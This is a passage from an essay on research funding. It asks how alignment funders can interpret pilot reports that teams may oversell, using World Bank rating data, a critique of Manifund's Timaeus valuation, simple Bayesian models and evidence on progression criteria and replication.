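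Open Philanthropy's policy partly allowed for this difference, since it made the calls central to renewals while giving up on close tracking. A call can reveal more than a written report. A grantmaker could ask the lie-detection team how many tasks it had tried and hear about the three where the probe did no better than the text monitor. But a grantmaker who doesn't know the field may not think to ask. The answers also come from the team, and a grantmaker who recommended the first grant may hope to hear that it went well.

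Calls are most useful when the grantee has results that can be counted. Open Philanthropy funded Protect the People, a group that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The group aimed to place 150 farmers but placed 58, and Open Philanthropy declined to renew the grant largely because of that shortfall. Two of the participating farms secured another 59 visas after the grant ended, so even this result was not final.

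Davis wrote that most grants, particularly for advocacy and for building new fields, produced no clear success or failure. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for three policy and advocacy groups after check-ins that turned up no major news. This may have been the right decision, since a group can do good work for years before anything visible changes. But a funder without clear results to judge relies on its general impression of the team, which the team can improve by overselling its results.

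### How often outside raters disagree with project teams

Nobody appears to have compared alignment teams' ratings of their own pilots with independent ratings of the same work. The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, has compared the two kinds of rating for thousands of its projects.

When a World Bank project ends, the staff member who led the Bank's team prepares a completion report, rating on a six-point scale how far the project achieved its main objectives and how efficiently. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which answers to the board and not to the managers responsible for lending, then reviews every report and gives its own rating. It completed 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year.

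Most projects get only a desk review, in which the reviewer reads the team's report and interviews the last team leader. For the rest, evaluators also visit the country, inspect sites and talk to officials and the people the project was meant to help. The rating from this field evaluation replaces the one from the desk review.

Qian, Vreeland and Zhao (2025), in *Strategic Evaluations*, compared the teams' ratings with the evaluation group's for 3,021 projects evaluated from 2007 to 2020. The group lowered nearly 30% of the teams' ratings and raised fewer than 3%. If the teams' mistakes had been random, the group should have raised about as many ratings as it lowered.

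| Type of review | Evidence used | Projects | Ratings lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | The team's report, existing documents and an interview with the team leader | 2,673 | 26% |
| Field evaluation | New evidence from visits and interviews | 348 | 49% |

The desk reviews are the closest match to a funder reading a pilot report because the reviewers relied mostly on the team's own account. They still gave a lower rating than the team did in about a quarter of cases.

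The 49% for field evaluations is harder to interpret because the evaluation group does not choose these projects at random. One reason it chooses a project is that the rating may be in dispute. Visits probably uncover problems that a desk review misses, but the group would not necessarily lower half of all ratings if it visited every project.

A lower rating also doesn't mean that the team exaggerated. The World Bank's *Behind the Mirror* (2016), the evaluation group's own study of the system, found that the group had lowered the ratings of 34% of projects that ended in the 2012 to 2014 financial years. Reviewers cited weak or missing evidence in 70% of a random sample of 105 of these cases. Some of those projects may have worked well, but nobody collected the data to show it.

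When a pilot's result is ambiguous, whether the idea failed or the test was inconclusive matters less to a funder considering a renewal than to the alignment team. The team may be right that its idea works, but the funder still has little reason to believe it.

In other ways, the teams were more optimistic than the gap between the ratings suggests. Staff told the evaluation group that managers sometimes advised them to propose a lower rating than they thought fair, to avoid a downgrade. The group also did not check some of the Bank's work, including research and advice for governments. Staff gave 92% of these products satisfactory ratings, some of which the group considered unrealistically high. In June 2015, 255 completion summaries for this unchecked work were overdue, compared with 6 completion reports for projects.

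The team and the reviewer can also make the same mistake. Most completion reports did not try to rule out other explanations for a project's results. Among those with any evidence on outcomes, 58% only compared conditions before and after the project, with no control group. If incomes rose after the Bank financed a road, both the team and the reviewer might credit the road when the cause was growth across the whole economy.

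The outside raters have biases too. Kilby and Michaelowa, in *What Influences World Bank Project Evaluations?*, tested many political factors and found evidence of bias only when a country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Qian and colleagues found a bias in favor of countries that had helped start a rival bank led by China. From 2016, when the rival opened, field evaluators were 37 to 39 percentage points less likely to lower the ratings of these countries' projects than would otherwise be expected. That estimate comes from only 348 field evaluations, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

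Checking can also make reports less frank. Interviewees told the World Bank evaluators that teams sometimes ignored critical issues or chose their evidence to defend a rating. One said team leaders were "not fully candid" because they feared how reviewers would use their words. Staff also complained that it was hard to set objectives for innovative and pilot projects under the rating system. The Bank's management replied that the evaluation group's own methods helped cause this behaviour. These complaints support Open Philanthropy's preference for informal calls, since a grantee may admit more in conversation than in a graded report.

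The World Bank's record shows that when people misrate their own projects, they usually rate them too high, even when they know that someone will check. The Bank's percentages are not estimates for alignment research, however, because its projects have formal objectives and its team leaders are permanent staff, whereas an alignment team may have no written target and may need the next grant to pay its salaries.

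### When funders report their own successes

Many funders have to raise money too, and a grantee that looks successful helps them do it. In 2026 Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, and ideally $5 million, to run its regranting programme again, much like a grantee applying for renewal. Manifund argued that because its giving is hits-based, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our ...". The first success it listed was the $143,000 that its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023.

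If one grant did more good than the whole programme cost, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant failed. But that conclusion depends on valuing the one grant correctly, and Manifund picked it from more than 300, so the winner's curse makes an overestimate more likely.

Manifund (2026) valued the $143,000 grant to Timaeus by estimating what an early investor would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of that sum, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total cost of Manifund's regranting.

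The calculation treats all of a year's donations as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same share of its impact each year. The second assumption lets Manifund use the money raised as a measure of value. If investors pay 53 times as much for the same fraction of a company, they must think the whole company is worth 53 times as much.

But Manifund left out that a startup's early investors own a smaller part of it each time it sells new shares. Timaeus raised money again in 2024 and 2025, before the 2026 merger. If it had sold 20% of itself each year, the 2023 investors would have kept 80% × 80% × 80%, or about 51%, of their original stake. The $7.6 million would then fall to $3.9 million, which is less than the programme cost. The same would be true if Timaeus had sold anything more than about 12% a year.

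| Version of the calculation | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| As Manifund published it | $7.6 million |
| With 50% of Resolution's grant credited to Timaeus | $19.1 million |
| With 10% credited to Timaeus | $3.8 million |
| With 20% credited, and 20% of Timaeus sold each year | $3.9 million |
| Before the merger, using Coefficient Giving's two 2025 grants | $0.8 million |

Manifund calls its 20% conservative because it estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from UK AISI. That is reasonable, but whether this one grant pays for the programme depends on the percentage chosen. In the last row, a single funder's decision, Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, raised the value about ninefold, although Timaeus' earlier research had not changed.

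Using later funding to measure the success of research has a deeper problem. Investors who overvalue a startup lose money, because it must eventually make a profit from its customers. A research group's later funders may never find out whether they overvalued it, and Manifund's calculation would be the same if they had.

Later funders may also rely on earlier funders' decisions. *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's 2025 review of Manifund's grants, quotes Timaeus' founder, Jesse Hoogland, as "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in winning later grants. If a second funder gives money because the first one did, or because it read the same report, its decision is not an independent judgment of the research, and an oversold pilot could attract the same series of grants as an excellent one.

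Nothing in the public record shows that this happened with Timaeus. Coefficient Giving's investigations typically take one to three months, and by 2026 it could examine three years of the team's published work. The size of the grant suggests that Coefficient Giving thought highly of Resolution's people and plans, but it doesn't show what the funder thought of the 2023 pilot.

Even if Timaeus's research is excellent, Manifund's grant did not cause all of its value. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have won its later funding anyway, and credited Manifund with helping it start several months sooner. A donor who makes a project happen sooner can claim credit only for the time gained, whereas an investor earns the same return whether or not someone else would have bought the shares.

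Manifund argues that starting a safety project even three months earlier could matter a lot, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI takes over AI research. It also wants donors who spot good projects early to gain influence, as successful investors do, which might discourage funders from waiting for one another to pay. These are good arguments for funding people quickly, and they don't depend on the $7.6 million figure. But if regrantors gained influence whenever their grantees raised more money, they would have a reason to promote those grantees to other funders, and an oversold pilot would benefit them as well as the team.

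Some of the other successes in Manifund's appeal have better evidence. One regrantor gave $190,000 to develop a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test for methods that make models forget such information. Two much smaller grants supported interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used. Researchers who use a tool in their own work are testing it in a way that a second funder reading a report is not.

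In his review, Richardson called his judgements low-confidence and said he was not well placed to assess Timaeus' research agenda. Yet he also wrote that the agenda's key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated, when Timaeus had already moved to more cautious wording. A reader could easily mistake his summary for independent confirmation.

He also listed three grants that he considered poor fits for the programme:

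- Epoch AI, a research organisation, received $200,000 to pilot a new test of AI abilities. It kept the details confidential, and Richardson worried that the test might speed up AI development.
- The Center for AI Safety received $250,000 for a publishing platform from a regrantor who was also its executive director. He objected to being on the list, partly because the platform had launched only two weeks earlier.
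- SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, received $100,000. Richardson feared it was growing too fast for its leadership, though the regrantor stood by the grant.

Manifund deserves credit for criticising its own grants by name, which few funders do. But it added that it was not calling these grants bad, and it criticised none of them because the research had failed. Manifund publishes a list of all its regrants, so donors can look for failures themselves, but they would have to find out what became of more than 300 grants. Sempere could not determine this for 6 of the 23 grants he checked.

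## How much a funder can still learn from oversold reports

A funder who knows that teams exaggerate can still learn something from their reports. How much depends on how often pilots succeed, how often teams oversell and whether they all do it to the same degree. Nobody has measured any of these in alignment, so the main example below uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine.

### One hundred pilots

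Suppose 10 of 100 neglected directions are good, meaning a full project would succeed. A pilot comes out positive for 70% of good directions and 20% of bad ones. If every team reports honestly, the funder receives 25 positive reports, 7 on good directions and 18 on bad ones. A positive report therefore raises the chance that a direction is good from 10% to 28%.

The strength of a report as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the direction is good than if it is bad. For an honest positive report, that is 70% ÷ 20%, or 3.5. The funder can apply it to any starting odds:

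> odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3.5 to 9, a probability of 28%. A report with a ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

Suppose that half of the 75 teams without a positive result report one anyway. Three of the 75 have good directions and 72 have bad ones, so on average this adds 1.5 positive reports on good directions and 36 on bad ones. The funder now has 62.5 positive reports, and only 13.6% of them concern good directions. The likelihood ratio has fallen to 85% ÷ 60%, or about 1.4.

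A negative report is still as informative as before, because only teams with negative results send one, and 4% of their directions are good whether or not other teams oversell. But the funder now gets 37.5 of these reports instead of 75, so it can rule out half as many directions.

If the funder has money for 25 follow-on grants and picks at random among the positive reports, the results look like this:

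| Share of other pilots reported as positive | Positive reports | Share of these that are good | Likelihood ratio | Good directions among 25 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 28% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 10% | 32.5 | 22.5% | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 43.75 | 17.7% | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 13.6% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| All | 100 | 10% | 1 | 2.5 |

Without any pilots, 25 grants chosen at random would include 2.5 good directions. Honest pilots add 4.5, but pilots oversold at the 50% rate add only 0.9, so overselling at that rate removes four-fifths of the benefit. The funder loses more good directions when the rate rises from zero to 25% than when it rises from 25% to 100%.

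Overselling can do more damage to a funder that requires a minimum chance of success. If a full project costs $1 million and a good direction is worth $5 million, a grant is worth making only when the chance of success is above 20%. With honest reports, the funder spends $25 million on projects worth $35 million. If overselling lowers the chance of success to 13.6%, the funder should fund none of the projects, and the $5 million it spent on 100 pilots at $50,000 each is wasted. Positive reports fall below this funder's standard once more than one in six of the other teams oversells.

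A funder that practises hits-based giving might value a good direction at $20 million and accept a 5% chance of finding one. If it has enough money, it will fund all 62.5 positive reports and back 8.5 good directions, more than the 7 it would have found with honest reports. But the 37.5 extra grants contain only 1.5 good directions, at a cost of $25 million each. The funder loses money because that is $5 million more than it thinks a good direction is worth, whereas the stricter funder's loss comes from giving up.

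### Which assumptions drive the result

The arithmetic comes from medical research. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) defines bias as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. Its formula gives the same 13.6% when one hypothesis in ten is true, studies have the success rates above, and bias is 50%.

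Ioannidis assumed that bias affects true and false ideas equally. Dropping this assumption changes little here. The share of positive reports that come from good directions would be 16% if the 37.5 oversold pilots included all three of the good directions with negative results, and 11.2% if they included none. Both are below the stricter funder's 20%.

The starting share of good directions matters more. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions pessimistic. If 30 of the 100 directions were good, 60% of honest positive reports and 38% of oversold ones would be right. The likelihood ratios would be the same, but the stricter funder could keep making grants. Real directions also vary in value, and a funder may care more about finding one outstanding direction than about the number of good ones.

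Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model severely limits how much any study can prove. Ioannidis gave a formula for this limit in his 2007 reply. For pilots, the limit can be low even with perfect experiments. Suppose all 10 good directions and no bad ones came out positive, but half of the other 90 teams still reported success. The funder would have 55 positive reports, of which 18% would be for good directions, compared with 28% when teams honestly report noisy experiments.

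The limit shows that better experiments are not enough if reporting stays the same, but reporting would probably change too. A perfect pilot would leave very little ambiguity to exploit, so far fewer than half of the teams could present a failure as a success without fabricating data. Goodman and Greenland's complaint applies here too, because the pilot model assumes a fixed rate of overselling however clear the data are.

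The model also treats all positive reports as identical. In practice, a funder who reads the code or knows the field can often tell strong positive reports from weak ones and do better than picking at random.

### When everyone exaggerates equally

Experienced grantmakers may reply that they know applicants exaggerate, so they discount what they read. The economist Bengt Holmström modelled a similar problem in managers' careers, where a manager puts in extra effort to seem more able. Employers expect this and allow for it, so nobody is fooled. But the manager has to keep it up, because employers would take ordinary effort for low ability. Economists call this signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics and found that the results were qualitatively the same.

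Suppose every team in the earlier safety-test example adds 5 points to its reported gain, perhaps by comparing its method with a slightly weak baseline. The funder subtracts 5 from each gain and recovers the original results. It would underrate only a team that added nothing, as when an honest "one in three" was read as one in six.

This defence works only if different results still lead to different reports. If every team with a negative result calls its direction "promising" and every team with a positive result calls it "outstanding", a funder who knows this can still tell which result each team got. But in the 100-pilot example, the funder already discounts perfectly. It knows that half of the other teams oversell, and 13.6% is the correct answer given that knowledge. It can't do better because some negative results have produced the same report as the positive ones.

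### When some teams exaggerate more than others

Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia modelled company accounts in which managers can inflate reported earnings, and each manager has private reasons to inflate them more or less. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017) explain in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports* that investors who know a manager's motives can work out the exaggeration and remove it. If they don't know the motives, they can subtract only the average exaggeration, and the rest adds noise to the reported earnings.

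The earlier formula for shrinking a pilot's result, which turned a 9.6-point gain into 3.5, can include this noise. Suppose half of the teams add 10 points and half add nothing. The average exaggeration is 5 points and its variance is 25, which joins the prior variance of 9 and the error variance of 16:

> multiplier = 9 ÷ (9 + 16 + 25) = 0.18

The funder subtracts 5 from each result and multiplies by 0.18 instead of 0.36. Its estimate is then 0.8 for an honest team that measured a gain of 9.6 points, and 2.6 for a team that measured the same gain but reported 19.6. The funder's estimates are right on average, but they are less sensitive to every result and favour the team that exaggerated.

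In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, managers inflate their reports less when investors give those reports less weight. A sceptical funder may therefore get somewhat more honest reports.

Ferri and colleagues tested the theory using a 2006 US rule that made companies disclose much more about how they paid their executives. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply first, so the researchers compared them with companies whose years ended between September and November. The December companies' share prices became about 20% more responsive to earnings surprises, relative to the other group's. The increase appeared only among profitable companies. Investors seem to have trusted reported earnings more once they understood the managers' motives. A funder who doesn't know whether a team has two months' or two years' salary left has the same difficulty in deciding how far to trust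 its results, although grant decisions are very different from share prices.

Larger grants may make pilot reports less informative. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) modelled people who differ both in what they would naturally do and in how easily they can game a measure. As the stakes rise, people's behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about the quality the observer wanted to measure. Frankel and Kartik also found that showing the same behaviour to more observers can make it less informative for the original ones. The first funder may therefore learn less from a pilot report that could bring in $5 million from several funders than from a private note about a $25,000 grant.

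A funder could respond by distrusting the most spectacular results. Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, studied someone deciding whether to keep an agent who can make their own results more or less noisy. The best policy was to keep agents with moderately good results and reject those with extreme ones. This fits the finding that machine-learning papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. But the rule would serve a funder looking for rare breakthroughs badly, because real breakthroughs also have extreme results and would be rejected.

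### Claims that nobody can check

A funder can often check a team's data, but not its statement that the method will probably work on much larger models. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a team can make them freely and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the standard analysis, showed that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly convey only broad categories.

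Suppose a research direction's promise is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100, and the funder wants its support to match that score. The team knows the score but wants the funder to treat it as 10 points higher. If the funder believed exact scores, the team would add 10 to its own, so the funder can't believe them. In the standard version of the model, where losses grow with the square of the error, the team can credibly say only whether the score is above or below 30. The funder then treats the score as 65 if the team says "above" and 15 if it says "below". At exactly 30, the team wants to be treated as a 40, which is midway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

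The team could convey three categories if it wanted only 5 extra points, but no information if it wanted 25 or more. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, speakers can reveal everything to a listener who shares their interests, but nothing useful to one whose interests are exactly opposite.

Alignment researchers share some of their funders' interests. Most presumably want the field to succeed and would rather not spend two years on a dead end, so a funder can learn something from their enthusiasm. But a team that needs the money to pay next month's salaries would sound enthusiastic whether or not it expected the project to work. A funder should trust "this won't work" more than "this will", and shouldn't read much into the difference between "promising" and "very promising".

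Data are harder to inflate than opinions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which speakers can withhold evidence but can't lie about it. Pilot reports contain both opinions and data, so a funder might reasonably ignore a team's forecast while learning a lot from its results.

### When picking the best result is harmless

A funder can learn more from a selectively reported result than from an honest report of a single experiment. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proves this by comparing a random measurement with the highest of several measurements of the same thing, when the evaluator knows how many were taken.

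In the safety-test example, the best of five runs of the same pilot is about 4.7 points too high on average. If a funder knows about the five runs and subtracts 4.7, the remaining error is about 2.7 points, compared with 4 for a single run. The error is smaller because the best of five is nearly always too high, and by a similar amount each time, while a single run can be too high or too low.

| What the funder sees | Typical error after the best correction |
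|---|---|
| One run, chosen in advance | 4.0 points |
| The best of five runs, from a team known to have done five | 2.7 points |
| One run from half of the teams and the best of five from the rest, with no way to tell them apart | 4.1 points |
| The average of all five runs | 1.8 points |

The benefit depends on the kind of noise. Normal (bell-curve) noise rarely produces an enormous fluke. Exponential noise does so more often, and the best of five runs then has a typical error of about 4.8 points, compared with 4 for a single run. Di Tillio and colleagues found that, if F is the probability that the noise falls below a given value, picking the highest result always helps when the curve log(−log F) bends downwards and always harms when it bends upwards. For noise with a Gumbel distribution, the curve is a straight line. Picking the best result then adds a constant to the score, and a funder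 who subtracts it learns exactly as much as from a single run.

A score averaged over hundreds of test questions has roughly normally distributed noise. But errors in an alignment pilot can also produce a huge false gain, such as a bug that leaks the answers to the model. If one of many runs has such a bug, a team that picks the best run is likely to pick that one.

A funder is also worse off when a team hides every result below a fixed bar than when it reports the best of a fixed number of results. Di Tillio and colleagues showed that with normally distributed noise, the evaluator loses when every result it sees has already cleared a threshold. A team creates this situation when it reruns a pilot until the gain is statistically significant.

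How much a funder can learn also depends on whether it knows the results were selected. In a 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues considered an evaluator who can't tell whether it is seeing a single measurement or the better of two. This uncertainty made the evaluator worse off, though it often still did better than with a single random measurement. In the table, that advantage disappears with five runs instead of two. The 2018 version also found that an evaluator inclined to reject can sometimes gain from selection it is unaware of, because the extra acceptances include enough good options. The funder in the 100-pilot example is inclined to reject, but selection in that paper always starts from real measurements, while the oversold reports in the example don't depend on the pilot's result at all.

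*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) similarly finds that selected data are harder to interpret when the receiver can't tell how much data the sender had, although good evidence can partly make up for this. It also suggests that senders may collect too much data when data are cheap, because a larger pool gives them more to choose from. This is a practical concern for alignment funders because AI agents can test 150 variants for the price of a few.

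### Whether readers discount enough

These models all assume that the reader makes the right correction. In theory, a suspicious enough reader can even force full disclosure. Suppose a funder knows that the lie-detection team tested its probe on five tasks but sees results for only two. If the funder assumes the worst about the other three, the team will want to reveal any result that is better than that. The funder will then think even less of the results still missing, until the team gains nothing by hiding any.

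In experiments, people are often less suspicious than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and their guesses about how the others would react were accurate on average. Many of the others were not sceptical enough about missing information unless they received repeated feedback on their mistakes. Funders rarely get such feedback, since the outcome of a follow-on grant may take years to become clear.

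In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who choose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. But *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites both experiments as evidence that people are not sceptical enough and partly neglect selection. So the theory seems to predict the direction of people's behaviour better than how much they correct for selection.

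People also differ in how much they correct for selection. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored selection or fully corrected for it. A team might therefore face one evaluator who takes its report at face value and another who discounts it heavily.

Professional grantmakers have read many more applications than laboratory participants and may be warier. But if the stricter funder in the 100-pilot example took every positive report at face value, it would think each had a 28% chance of being right. It would spend $25 million on follow-on grants and get back $17 million worth of good directions.

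### What happens to the candid team

The same 13.6% can also arise when half of the teams report honestly and the other half always report success. Suppose each group has 50 directions, of which 5 are good.

| Type of team | Positive reports | Share of these that are good | What the funder infers | Grants received, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 12.5 | 28% | 13.6% | 5 |
| Always positive | 50 | 10% | 13.6% | 20 |

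The funder can't tell the two kinds of report apart, so it gives both the same estimate, 13.6%. This halves the value of a candid team's good result and makes a worthless report from a team that always reports success look slightly encouraging. The two groups' research directions are equally good, but the always-positive teams win four times as many grants because candid teams disqualify themselves three times out of four by not reporting success.

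A stricter funder, with its minimum of 20%, makes no grants because it can't tell which teams are candid. If it could, it would fund the candid teams' 12.5 positive reports, spending $12.5 million and getting good directions worth $17.5 million.

A team whose reports are always positive may sincerely believe in every direction it tries, but the funder learns as little from its reports as it would if the team were lying. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model a related case, in which a speaker knows no more than the listener but talks anyway. They take up the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that people who are indifferent to the truth do more harm to it than liars. The pilot example gives his claim some support, because a funder could learn a great deal from a team that always reported the opposite of what it found, but learns nothing from one whose report never changes.

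### Reputation in a small field

Candid teams can show that they are candid over several pilots. In the example, only candid teams report negative results, so once a team has reported one, the funder can read its next positive report as 28%. Candid teams report a negative result three times out of four, so after two pilots on unrelated directions, 94% of them will have reported at least one. A team that gives up a grant today by admitting failure may therefore have a much better chance next time.

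Alignment is a small enough field that a team can sometimes benefit from admitting a failure. Commenters praised Redwood Research, for example, when it corrected its overstated result. But admitting a failure doesn't help a team if it runs out of money before its next pilot, or if the next evaluator never hears about the earlier report.

A team can also fake candour. If funders trusted anyone who had reported a failure, a team could report that a side project failed and keep overselling its main one. Admitting a failure is convincing evidence of honesty only when the team loses something it wanted by doing so.

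Where reputation doesn't protect candid teams, they have reason to leave the field or start overselling too. Suppose only the 25 funded teams stay, and new teams copy them. Four-fifths of the next 100 reports would then come from teams that always claim success. After a positive report, the chance that the direction was good would be 11%, barely above the 10% the funder started with.

That is an extreme case. Some unfunded teams find money elsewhere, and many researchers would keep reporting honestly even if they lost grants for it. In the survey of Belgian grant applicants, researchers who admitted to more questionable practices did not report winning more grants, which suggests that the penalty for honesty may be smaller than in the example. No comparable survey exists for alignment, and a survey of current applicants misses researchers who have stopped applying.

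## Ways of getting a more accurate pilot report

If a funder and each team agree before the pilot starts on which results would end the work, the funder can more easily tell candid teams from those that always report success.

### Agreeing on what would count as failure

Progression criteria are targets, set before a pilot starts, that a team must meet to justify a larger study. Readers can use them to check whether the team switched its measure, left out its worst tasks, or asked for a larger study after missing its target. They take little time to write, but they don't correct for lucky results or stop a team from claiming that its result applies to superhuman AI.

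The evidence on progression criteria, the results a pilot must reach for a larger trial to be judged feasible, comes from medicine. Pilots there usually test whether a larger trial is practical, not whether the treatment works. In *The reporting of progression criteria in protocols of pilot trials*, Mbuagbaw, Kosa and colleagues (2019) describe a pilot on preventing blood clots whose investigators would judge a larger trial feasible if at least 70% of eligible patients completed a risk assessment form. The review covered 227 pilot protocols published from 2013 to 2017, and only 45 (20%) contained progression criteria.

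It is less clear that setting criteria makes teams more candid. For *Determining external randomised pilot trial feasibility in preparation for a definitive trial*, Mellor, Dutton and Hopewell (2023) surveyed researchers who had published a pilot's plan or results. Of those who replied, 89 had finished their pilots.

| What the researchers said | Published criteria (55 pilots) | No published criteria (34 pilots) |
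|---|---|---|
| Larger trial feasible as planned | 25 (45%) | 17 (50%) |
| Feasible with changes | 23 (42%) | 15 (44%) |
| Not feasible | 4 (7%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unclear | 3 (5%) | 1 (3%) |
| Won funding for the larger trial, of those with a decision | 12 of 16 | 9 of 13 |

Overall, 90% of teams called a larger trial feasible, some only with changes. The figure was 87% for teams with criteria and 94% for teams without. With so few pilots, the true figure for teams without criteria could be anywhere from 19 points higher than for teams with them to 5 points lower. The groups also overlap a little, since two teams counted as having criteria said they had not really set them in advance, and five counted as having none said they had.

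Of the 55 teams with criteria, 26 (47%) met all of them, so at least 22 teams called a larger trial feasible after missing at least one. Much of this may be proper use of the criteria rather than overselling. If a team recruits too few patients and decides to add more hospitals, it has used the pilot as intended. Also, 25 teams called the trial feasible without changes, close to the 26 that met every criterion, although the survey does not report whether they were the same teams.

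Only 36% of the researchers replied, and Mellor and colleagues acknowledge that those with good news may have been keener to reply. If teams with feasible trials were twice as likely to reply, the true share of feasible trials would be 82% instead of 90%. If they were three times as likely, it would be 75%. An earlier count of completed pilots from one British funding programme found that 64% were feasible. Teams with feasible trials would have to have been five times as likely to reply for the survey to match that figure, so the low response rate probably explains only part of the gap.

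Published reports from the same pool of trials show a similar pattern without relying on anyone's reply. *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial* (Mellor, Eddy and colleagues, 2021) found 37 completed pilots with criteria. Thirty of the teams intended to run a larger trial, but only 17 had strictly met all their criteria.

In the same review, only 12 of 160 plans and reports stated who had chosen the targets, and only 44 gave a reason for any of them. This suggests that a team could game the criteria by choosing a target it is almost sure to reach. For example, if the target were to beat the text monitor on at least one of five tasks, and each task were a coin toss, a worthless lie-detection probe would reach it 97% of the time.

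Funders can ask for progression criteria, but some applicants will still leave them out. The Research for Patient Benefit programme, a British public fund for medical research, has told applicants since July 2017 to include clear criteria. *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials* (Mellor, Harwood and colleagues, 2022) examined applications decided in the following two years, about half of which answered calls launched before the guidance. Criteria appeared in 51% of the 95 outline applications and 73% of the 49 full ones. The programme funded nine full applications that had none. Among the full applications, 74% of those funded and 71% of those rejected had criteria, so a team gained little by including them. The sample may not be representative, because only 89 of the 236 lead applicants agreed to share their applications.

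### Criteria for an alignment pilot

The lie-detection team could have agreed on criteria like these before spending its $40,000:

- **Test.** The team develops the probe on tasks of its own choice and then stops changing it. An outside expert picks 20 new tasks. The text monitor gets as much tuning as the probe.
- **Measure.** The result is the probe's accuracy minus the monitor's, in percentage points, averaged over the 20 tasks.
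- **Go.** If the gain is 5 points or more, the team may apply for up to $600,000.
- **Change.** If the gain is at least 2 points but below 5, the funder pays for one more test on new tasks. The team says in advance what it will change, and there is no third test.
- **Stop.** If the gain is below 2 points, the team does not apply for more money for this idea unless somebody else produces new evidence.
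- **Early stop.** If the average gain over the first ten tasks is zero or less, the team ends the experiment and spends the remaining money on writing it up.
- **Report.** The team publishes all the task results and the number of probes it tried. Unplanned findings go in a separate section and do not count towards the decision.

In the original pilot, the results varied so much between tasks that the average of five had a standard error of about 3 points. If the new tasks vary as much, the average of 20 will have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the criteria will lead to these decisions:

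| True gain | Go | Change | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | under 1% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 points | 9% | 66% | 25% |
| 6 points | 75% | 25% | under 1% |

The early stop barely changes these figures. It would end half of the worthless pilots at the halfway point, but only about 8% of those with a true gain of 3 points and almost none of those with a gain of 6.

The main expense is testing on four times as many tasks. Mbuagbaw and colleagues describe a "traffic light" system for medical trials, in which green means go, amber means change the design and red means stop. A middle category like amber matters because without it, a team that narrowly missed its target would have to either give up or explain the miss away. Mbuagbaw and colleagues also cite a recommendation that funders and researchers agree on the criteria, which makes it harder for a team to set itself an easy target.

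Criteria can let a team change its question while making the change visible, so the funder can pay for a small test of the new question before paying for a large project based on it. Researchers may object that a pilot in a neglected direction is supposed to turn up surprises, and that fixed targets would make a team ignore them. When Timaeus found gentle developmental stages instead of sharp transitions, for example, a rigid rule might have ended a project that later did well. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs could also set a very high target for one unusual ability instead of a modest target for the average.

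### Promising to publish before anyone knows the result

A registered report goes further than preregistration because a journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. This removes most of the publication bias, and the public plan makes a switched measure easy to spot. If a funder also takes part, one review of the plan can decide both the grant and the publication. In psychology, registered reports support their hypotheses far less often than ordinary papers do, though publication bias is probably only part of the reason.

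For a pilot, the main drawback is delay. If review takes two months and the pilot takes four, the funder waits six months for an answer instead of four. A journal may also be unwilling to take part. The Alignment Journal, for instance, rejects papers on training techniques that rest mainly on performance scores, and many alignment pilots produce little besides such scores. A funder could get much of the benefit without a journal by publishing every plan when it makes the grant and every final report when the grant ends, with an exception for dangerous results.

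A team can game a registered report by running the experiment first and filing the plan afterwards. This used to take months of secret work, but AI agents can now test an alignment method for a few dollars an hour, so a team could learn the result over a weekend. Cheating this way would be much harder if an outsider chose some of the tasks after the funder approved the plan.

### Having outsiders repeat the experiment

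Having a second team repeat the pilot can correct for both luck and overselling. In the 100-pilot example, where half of the teams without a positive result report one anyway, a direction with a positive report has a 13.6% chance of being good. If outsiders with nothing to gain repeat the pilot, that chance rises to about 36% if their result is positive and falls to about 6% if it is negative.

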